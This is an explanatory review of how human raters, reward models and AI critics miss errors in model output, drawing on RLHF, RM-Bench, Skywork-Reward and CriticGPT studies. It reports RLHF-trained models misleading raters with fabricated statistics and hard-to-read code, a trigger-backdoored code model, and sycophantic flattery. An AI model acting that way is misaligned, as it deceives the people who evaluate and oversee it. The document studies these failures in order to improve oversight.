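People who fall for the Moses illusion seem to have some doubts. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, had people answer under time pressure while doing a second task, then let them reconsider without a time limit. Some people avoided the illusion in their first, rushed answer, so noticing the error doesn't always take deliberation. Those who fell for it were less confident than they were on questions with no error, even when rushed. Developers who record raters' confidence could use this doubt, unless a model learns to write answers that remove it.

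### Raters before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's natural flaws harder for people to catch. They had people rate the output of two models before and after RLHF. Each model had about seven billion parameters, which was small even at the time.

In the question-answering task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the whole passage takes about 15 minutes, so they could only search it for relevant parts. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could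 write their own tests and run the program. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts. They had no AI critic and no second debater arguing for the other side.

Wen and colleagues used three rewards in training. A task-specific reward model for the questions was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. A general one was trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between the raters' own verdicts (0.63).

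| | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' answers more often, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of these errors that raters caught is 100% minus the figure shown, so with the general reward it fell from 53% to 30%.

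Raters probably became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, as well as more willing to approve answers. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) quotes figures showing that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. Together with the changes in approval and in wrong verdicts, this implies that raters wrongly approved about nine more answers per 100 than before and wrongly rejected about two fewer. If they had only become more willing to approve, those two numbers should have been closer, because these raters weren't far from guessing to begin with.

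With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance, partly because Wen and colleagues counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection. An unsure rater was therefore marked wrong whenever the answer was correct. This scoring did not add to the false approvals, because being unsure about a wrong answer counted as catching it.

Raters made more errors after the model's training even though they spent at least as much time checking its work. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The increase was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters making more errors after training, depending on the setup. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less.

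### What the trained answers did differently

Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and then switched to the other, which raters noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent. It also selected convenient fragments of the passage and invented more convincing evidence.

One question was what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do. The model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. Before training, it argued loosely that publishers could invest the money in their operations and attract more authors. After training, it presented what looked like quotations, with named researchers and an estimate that open access would add $16 billion a year to the US economy. Wen and colleagues classify these statistics as fabricated. A rater commented: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."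 But the statistics were about national economies, so they wouldn't have supported the claim about publishers even if they had been real.

The trained programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. One trained program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find. The trained program's flaw was not small, but training had removed most of the signs that would have alerted a rater.

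Raters' confidence also became less useful for spotting wrong answers. When answering questions, the trained model got more wrong answers approved with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the raters knew how easily a bug can go unnoticed. The payment rules discouraged raters from answering "not sure", so these percentages shouldn't be taken as true probabilities.

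Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a *probe*, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. The same method had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared.

### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues described their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The reward models for the question-answering task never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't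 contain enough information to answer the question, which left the model to guess and then defend its guess.

When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the general reward, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. They then gave both models the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

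They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their experiments casts doubt on this. When they withheld the text again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as reward rose, so the change of model or prompts must have mattered too. Their definition of the problem is also narrow, because it excludes a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, and such a model could still mislead people.

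Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that popular training software commonly cuts inputs, and that leaving out the passage imitates raters who don't have time to check a long text. They call their setup a *model organism*, meaning a model built to show a problem so that researchers can study it. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended. A commenter objects that the original paper presented the setup as natural and that later papers cited it that way.

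The commenter is right about the presentation. An appendix lists what the reward models received, and the passage isn't on the list. But the list also omits the passage from the entry for the model in training, which saw part of it, so a reader could easily take the list as shorthand. A reviewer would have had to suspect an omission and open the code, much as the referees had to notice facts missing from a trial report.

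The human results still stand, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study and don't dispute that these raters approved most of the wrong answers. It is unclear how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The reply is right that raters often can't check what they rate, but a developer can give the reward model the whole passage even if the raters had no time to read it. The programming result is less affected. The code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

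Both sides accept that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. A related failure is *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who felt like both a "god" and a "prophet". An observer can spot such flattery more easily than a false step in an argument, although the flattered user may not.

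### Planted errors in AI advice

Doctors who check AI advice know far more about the subject than Wen's raters did about their passages, but they also miss errors. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's ordinary advice, and the other half received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. All of them were free to ignore the advice and to consult the usual medical references.

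Physicians given sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. The average understates the effect because the second group's advice contained errors in only half of the cases. If this group matched the other on the three cases with sound advice, it was about 29 percentage points less accurate on the three with flawed advice. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence, evidently persisted despite the training and an average of more than 12 minutes per case.

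Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

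According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The trained model's arguments had much the same effect on Wen's raters.

Outside medicine, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used a language model for quizzes, article summaries and trip planning. The researchers had altered the model to give plausible misinformation. People who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task. Some of them hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it anyway. Those who did better studied the task first and went through the material in more detail.

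### Errors the models made themselves

Studies of natural flaws are smaller but show similar behaviour. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people each used ChatGPT-4o to answer three questions and could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and they accepted nine of these. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence was 6.15 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.97 when they accepted a right one. Nine cases are too few to compare the averages closely, but they show no sign of the doubt that Beucler and colleagues found. Unlike the Moses questions, ChatGPT's answers came with explanations.

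The participants then repeated the tasks with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, they gave the same answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

Checking sources was more useful. Across both rounds, people checked sources in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and gave the right answer in seven. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, a small error that made the result wrong by an enormous factor. One participant accepted the answer at first and found the mistake only after checking the sources. People who are already suspicious may be more likely to check, so the seven correct answers don't prove that checking helped.

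In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of those who had come across false statements from AI named poor content quality as the main way they recognised them. This method misses well-written errors, and people who rely on it won't know how many they missed. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators took dense answers with many references to be good, whether or not the references were credible, and missed some factual errors. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that seeing a model's answers can also raise people's confidence, though accuracy generally stayed between 60% and 75% with or without them.

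Specialists know better what to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts who judged answers about scholarly papers brought up incorrect content before receiving a list of error types. Several worried that plausible but partly wrong statements would mislead non-experts. In some answers, tangential background obscured the central error and made it harder to verify. Specialists may also gain less from the AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement.

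A rater can also reject a wrong answer without finding what is wrong with it. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of 11 languages and an automated inspector judged 179 pieces of model reasoning. They agreed on whether the final answer was right, which was easy to judge because they could all see the correct number, but they did not agree on why the reasoning had failed. A developer who trains a model on explanations of its errors would also need those explanations to be right.

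Review works better when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, cites a study in which human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was at the consultation can compare the draft with what they remember, whereas Wen's raters had three minutes with an unfamiliar passage. In simulations, some consequential errors still got past reviewers, and omissions may be especially hard to spot.

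## Reward models: one wrong word in an otherwise identical answer

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues had a reward model score three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which scored 4.48, described the cat as an illustration of quantum *superposition* because it is both alive and dead in its sealed box until someone looks. A second answer differed only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". This made it wrong, because entanglement is a link between two particles and the cat is a single thing in two states at once, but it still scored 4.47. The third answer kept the wrong word, added a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", and received the highest score, 4.66.

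### What the training rewards

For each pair of answers in which a rater chose one and rejected the other, training adjusts the reward model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 becomes 50%, a gap of 1 becomes 73% and a gap of 3 becomes 95%. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the answer that the rater chose. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change it, and a score of 4.48 by itself doesn't show whether an answer is right.

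On this scale, the 0.01 gap between "superposition" and "entanglement" is a 50.25% preference for the correct answer. The longer wrong answer scores 0.18 higher than the correct one, which is a 54.5% preference for the wrong answer.

The formula doesn't include the reason for the rater's choice. In most training pairs the two answers differ in many ways, and the better one is often longer and more neatly formatted. The model can use any of these differences to lower the loss. Suppose raters chose the longer answer in 70% of the pairs, and the model can measure length but not correctness. It minimizes the average loss by scoring every longer answer ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, above the shorter one, which cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.61. After training, it gives the same lead to longer answers that are wrong.

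A real reward model can detect some errors, but it will still rely on length when it is uncertain. Length is also much easier to learn. Recognizing that "entanglement" is wrong requires some knowledge of physics, and the model has few examples to learn from if raters seldom see two answers that differ by a single word. In the cat example, the extra clause raised the score by 0.19, while the wrong word lowered it by about 0.01. Raters sometimes choose answers with errors they haven't noticed, and the model learns from those choices too.

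### How RM-Bench separates correctness from style

The cat comes from RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues built to measure how far reward models judge by style. It has 1,327 prompts in four domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | Factual errors that a model inserted when prompted to |
| Mathematics | 529 | A separate attempt at the problem with the wrong result |
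| Code | 228 | A separate attempt at the program that fails its tests |
| Safety | 441 | It refuses a harmless request or helps with a harmful one |

(The paper elsewhere gives 183 chat prompts, and its chat percentages fit that number better.) In 284 of the safety pairs, an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers in all the other pairs, so a weaker writer's style doesn't give the wrong one away there. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer so that there were three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, lists and bold type. A reward model has to score the correct answer above the wrong one in all nine combinations:

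| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct, formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

The easy, normal and hard scores are the averages of the cells with those labels. A model that judged only by style and favoured the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones, while one that judged only by correctness would score the same on all three.

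Only part of RM-Bench tests small flaws. In mathematics and code, the wrong answers were sampled separately rather than made by slightly editing the correct ones, so the two can differ from the first line. Some wrong answers still contain a small decisive flaw. For example, one task is to write a function that rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong solution uses Python's built-in `round`, which turns 14.5 into 14, and its longer versions also include the false claim that `round` does what the task requires. But the correct solution is built differently, so if a reward model ranks this pair wrongly, the cause may be something other than the rounding.

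The chat pairs come closest to minimal pairs, mainly in their concise versions, where correct and wrong answers both average 40 tokens. In the detailed versions, the wrong answers average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so even a "normal" chat comparison can slightly favour the wrong answer if the reward model scores longer answers higher.

### The scores in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best overall was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the company Skywork AI:

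| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety | 97.7% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Average | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

The hard average of 46.6% is worse than guessing, and it drops to 31% without the safety questions. Those questions pair a refusal with something like instructions for robbing a bank, and the two answers are so different that they are a poor test of how well reward models catch small flaws. The normal score is 74.7%, but as the first section showed, 75% on pairs can mean a hit rate of only about 37% on single answers.

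The three scores allow a rough estimate of how much style counted compared with correctness. Suppose being correct adds a fixed amount c to an answer's lead, a more elaborate style adds a fixed amount b, and the rest is normally distributed noise. The easy score then reflects c + b, the normal score c, and the hard score c − b. For mathematics, the three percentages convert to z-scores of 1.16, 0.41 and −0.57. That puts b at about 0.86 and c between 0.3 and 0.4, so a more elaborate style counted two to three times as much as correctness.

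Unlike the models that favoured elaborate answers, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct apparently preferred plainer text. In mathematics, it scored 60.0% on hard pairs, 52.3% on normal ones and 44.5% on easy ones, and it had almost no ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A high score on hard pairs is therefore impressive only if the score on normal pairs is also high.

Scoring correctness separately from style doesn't help if the model can't find the error. Nemotron-340B-Reward, a much larger model from Nvidia, gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity. Its correctness scores clearly separated good answers from bad ones only on the safety questions. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

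It is less clear how much these scores matter for the language models that developers train. Liu and colleagues examined language models that other researchers had trained with four reward models. The reward models' RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the language models' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks. Their scores on the original RewardBench, an earlier test that usually pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, had a correlation of 0.21. With only four reward models, neither correlation is reliable (p = 0.07 and 0.51).

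### What 40 million comparisons changed

By July 2025, the best scores were far higher. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the pairwise loss but changed the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to identify those with trustworthy labels.

People first checked a small set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims, and they had a language model run the code for programs. Language models then labelled many more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, looked at which human-checked pairs it got wrong, and found similar pairs to label. Eight rounds of this produced about one million pairs. In a second stage, reward models and language models sorted the rest without human help. The final training set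 had 26 million pairs.

In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement. When people checked pairs using only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When they also had search engines, AI tools and written guidance for each pair, the gain was 3.2 points. The raters in the previous section, who had three minutes and no outside sources, worked under conditions more like the first kind of checking.

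These are the RM-Bench scores for some of the resulting models, with the 2024 leader for comparison:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| V2, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5% | 84.1% | 67.8% |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

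The names after "V2" are those of the *base models*, the language models that the researchers turned into reward models. All the V2 models trained on the same 26 million pairs, but the last one also used pairs from the 14 million that the sorting had discarded. Its training reversed the labels on those discarded pairs, on the theory that correcting a wrong label makes a pair useful. Liu, Zeng and colleagues didn't check the reversed labels further, but adding these pairs raised the hard score by seven points.

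### General sensitivity or fit to the benchmark

The two V2 models with eight billion parameters were trained on the same pairs, yet their hard scores are 86.5% and 70.1%. The Llama model may be better at noticing errors, or it may have learned something particular to RM-Bench, such as what GPT-4o's wrong answers tend to look like.

Plain memorisation is unlikely, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every training pair that shared 13 words in a row with a benchmark question, and a stricter check later found no further overlap. But neither step would remove GPT-4o's typical mistakes on other questions, and the training data is largely text written by language models.

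A new test with different answers can help to decide between these explanations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. They then had the same model pad out the correct solution, to 477 words on average. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

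| Reward model | Ordinary correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 49.5% | 83.7% |

On solutions of ordinary length, the Skywork models ranked in almost the reverse of their RM-Bench order. The Llama model came last of the three, behind a model less than a tenth its size. Its 75.2% is also lower than its RM-Bench results would suggest. Its normal score there averaged 95.0% over four domains, so it must have scored at least 80% in mathematics even if it was perfect in the other three. RM-Bench takes its mathematics problems from MATH, which is considerably harder than GSM8K.

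One reason to discount this result is that the incorrect solutions came from the language model that the Skywork Llama model is built on, and a reward model may be especially likely to score its own base model's mistakes highly. But the AllenAI model has the same base and scored 81.2%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Tests with padded solutions show that the bias towards length has reversed in newer models. DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones at ordinary length, but scored the correct ones higher when they were padded. It would presumably have scored padded wrong ones higher too. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded, sometimes scoring a short wrong solution above it. Their developers had curated the training data to stop them from rewarding length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

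The V2 models look better on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best of several answers. On its factual questions, the 2024 Skywork model scored 69.9%. With 26 million pairs, the V2 Qwen3-8B model scored 79.8% and the V2 Llama-3.1-8B model 84.6%, which rose to 87.9% with 40 million pairs. The improvement since 2024 therefore also appears outside RM-Bench. The gap between the two base models is mostly confined to RM-Bench, at least in the subjects where correctness matters most. With 26 million pairs, they were five points apart on facts and less than one point apart in mathematics (77.6% and 77.0%). The Llama model led by much more in following precise instructions, with 66.2% against 49.1%.

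Most likely, better data made all these models more sensitive to errors, and some of the best model's 93.5% on hard pairs is specific to RM-Bench. Fein and colleagues didn't test the version with 40 million pairs. That version also did better than the others on RewardBench 2, so it might have done better on their problems too.

### Confident tone and the limits of removing a bias

Expressions of uncertainty also affect scores, as length and formatting do. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared them with plainly stated wrong ones. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time. Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, since most people prefer a direct answer, but a reward model that prefers the plainly stated wrong answer about three-quarters of the time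 will teach a language model to sound confident.

Changing the question can have a similar effect. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred agreement with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, though they had ranked the correct answer first on the same questions without the suggestion.

Some of these biases can be removed after training. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, from which it calculates the score. To correct for length, Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for padded correct solutions and for ordinary correct solutions, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction that represents length, and they removed each answer's component along that direction before the model scored it. With padded solutions, the AllenAI model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% and the Skywork Qwen3-8B model's from 71.0%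 to 81.4%, while the Skywork Llama model's hardly changed. The same technique worked for hesitant wording but not for agreement with the user, which seems to be mixed up with information the model needs.

With ordinary solutions, removing the length component made almost no difference to the newer models; the Skywork Llama model, for example, went from 75.2% to 75.3%. Removing it stops length from distorting a model's scores but doesn't help the model detect a calculation error.

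### Training on deliberately altered answers

Another approach is to give the reward model training pairs in which the surface can't stand in for correctness. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, make such pairs with a language model. They call an answer's real merits, such as accuracy and relevance, its *causal* attributes, and everything else that happens to go along with good ratings *spurious*. Their method, Crome, has five steps:

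1. For each question in an ordinary set of preference pairs, a language model lists the attributes that make an answer good.
2. It rewrites one of the answers to make a single attribute better or worse, and changes as little else as possible. An accurate answer might become slightly inaccurate, for instance. The label follows from the change: the original beats the worsened version, and an improved version beats the original.
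3. The researchers take pairs of answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the label is a tie, and training pushes the predicted preference towards 50%.
4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.
5. They train the final reward model on the original and the new pairs together.

The rewriting in step 2 produces something close to minimal pairs, but language models tend to change more than the intended quality. A clearer answer may also be longer, and the reward model could learn to reward the length. Step 3 counteracts this without requiring the researchers to know in advance which surface features cause trouble. If the reward model still scores the longer answer higher when both answers are irrelevant, its scores must depend on something other than relevance or accuracy, and the tie label penalises this.

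Crome improved average accuracy on the original RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and by up to 7.2% on its reasoning questions. Srivastava and colleagues also report better results when the reward model picks the best of many answers. But the paired answers in RewardBench tend to differ in many ways, so the gains don't show whether a Crome model would detect "entanglement". The flaws in the worsened answers were also planted, and reward models were worse at marking down errors that a language model made unprompted.

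*DynaCF*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), uses altered answers differently. It doesn't train on them at all, but uses them to find out which of the original pairs are teaching the wrong lesson. For each pair, simple rules produce versions of the chosen answer with the same content but less formatting, padding or stock phrasing. During training, the current reward model scores these versions too. If the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one shrinks a lot, or turns into a deficit, the model must have been relying on the surface. The pair then counts for less in the loss:

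weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here s is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty for each version that reverses the ranking. If a lead of 0.8 falls to 0.3 once the formatting is gone, s is 0.5 and the pair gets half weight. The minimum weight of 0.1 means no pair drops out entirely.

With Qwen3-4B as the base model, DynaCF raised the hard score on RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0% and the normal score from 74.4% to 78.2%. With Qwen3-8B, the hard score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, the hard score for Qwen3-4B fell to 38.5%, because a model that hasn't learned any shortcuts yet can't be used to identify which pairs encourage them.

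Most of the smaller model's gain came from safety (up 8.2 points) and chat (up 5.7). Mathematics rose by 1.9 points and code by 0.8. These gains are smaller, as one would expect, because the method reduces the weight of misleading pairs but doesn't give the model the knowledge to spot a wrong solution.

### Listing the differences before judging

Unlike the models so far, a *generative* reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which makes it possible to control what the verdict rests on. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, train such a model to compare two answers in a fixed order:

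1. It lists the concrete differences between the answers and marks each one as *material* or *immaterial*. Differences in facts, reasoning or compliance with the instructions are material. Length and decoration are immaterial unless the user asked for them.
2. It turns the material differences into criteria for this particular pair.
3. It judges both answers on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and picks a winner.

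In the Schrödinger's cat example, the method should find one material difference, "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and one immaterial difference, the remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The criterion would then be whether the answer names the right quantum phenomenon, and the extra remark would no longer count.

A model could still choose the longer answer first and then invent criteria to justify the choice. Chen, Huang and colleagues try to prevent this when they make the training examples. They have a larger model carry out each step separately, and when it writes the criteria, they show it only the question and the list of differences, not the answers. They discard an example if its verdict disagrees with the human label or if it contains a quotation that doesn't appear in the answers.

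After learning from 50,000 such examples, the model practises on 5,000 comparisons that it gets right only some of the time. Its reward for each attempt is

R = R_outcome × R_alignment

R_outcome is 1 for the correct verdict and 0 for the wrong one. R_alignment is the share of a reference list of important points that the model's own list matches. If the reference has four points and the model clearly identifies two of them, the reward is 0.5 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Each statement can match only one reference point, so a vague remark can't count several times. If the model lists more statements than the reference does, the extra ones don't count, so it gains nothing by listing every difference it can think of.

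The RIGHTDIFF model built on Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% on RM-Bench. In chat, the category with the small factual errors, it scored 73.1%, the highest in the researchers' comparison. The smaller RIGHTDIFF model was second with 71.2%. In mathematics, the larger model scored 75.9%, well below the 86.4% of JudgeLRM, another generative model built on Qwen3-8B.

 

Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that RIGHTDIFF surpasses all open-source reward models, but their comparison table leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. The V2 model built on Qwen3-8B, the same base model as RIGHTDIFF's, averages 82.6% on RM-Bench, and the best V2 model averages 96.0%. RIGHTDIFF's performance is still notable because it used only about 55,000 training examples, compared with 26 million pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2. Nobody has yet reported results for a model that is trained on the larger data set and also lists the differences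 between answers.

Listing differences also solves only part of the problem. A text-comparison program would find "entanglement" at once, but a judge has to know enough physics to see which word is right. The method also needs a second answer that gets the point right, because an error that both answers contain, or a necessary fact that both leave out, never appears in the list of differences.

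## AI critics trained on bugs that people planted

A critic looks for flaws in a single answer, so it doesn't need a second one for comparison. OpenAI tried critics on summaries before it tried them on programs. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other people found the flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with a model's critiques. The summaries' writers considered 71% of the complaints valid when people had critiques and 73% when they didn't, so the help didn't make people much less careful.

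The models could sometimes detect that an answer was bad without being able to describe the flaw. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model choose between two answers to the same question. It chose better using its own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw than using the flaws it could describe. A person who read only the critiques therefore missed part of what the model had detected, and this gap showed no sign of closing in larger models.

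### Planting the bugs

In June 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to find bugs in programs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce this strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

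A known bug makes critiques much easier to grade. To grade a critique of an unaltered program, the grader has to find out whether each complaint is true, which may take knowledge of an obscure library, and whether the critique left anything out. A grader who hasn't noticed a bug will give full marks to a critique that also misses it. When graders have planted the bug themselves, they only have to check whether the critique mentions it. Contractors agreed with each other more about whether a critique caught the known bug than about its other qualities, and having a known bug also made them agree more about which of two critiques was better overall.

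### Training and search

The training applies RLHF to critiques instead of answers. Models write several critiques of each program, and the contractor who planted the bug compares three of them with a fourth based on the contractor's description of the bug. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentions the planted bug, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it is overall. The reward model learns from the overall ratings.

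Knowing about the planted bug helps the contractor judge only whether the critique caught that bug. The contractor still has to judge any other complaints unaided, and the critic can learn to write complaints that sound right whether or not they are.

After training, McAleese and colleagues added a search that controls how much the critic complains. A critique consists of passages quoted from the program, each with a comment. The search forces the critic to begin another quotation, and so another complaint, even where it would have stopped. In the first round it produces four critiques and keeps the two with the highest reward scores. In each of three further rounds it extends the two survivors in four ways each, which makes 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques in all. It then returns the one with the highest total:

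total = reward score + b × number of quoted passages

Here b is a bonus for each complaint. Suppose a critique with two complaints has a reward score of 1.5 and one with four complaints has a score of 1.1. If b is 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.5, and the search returns the short critique. If b is 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, and the search returns the long one. Developers can therefore change the critic's threshold without retraining it. The standard version of CriticGPT made about four complaints per program.

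### Hits on planted and natural bugs

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted for a critique. Contractors who didn't know who had written the critiques preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the shorter human reviews, and secondarily to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular libraries. McAleese and colleagues expect that some people could beat the models.

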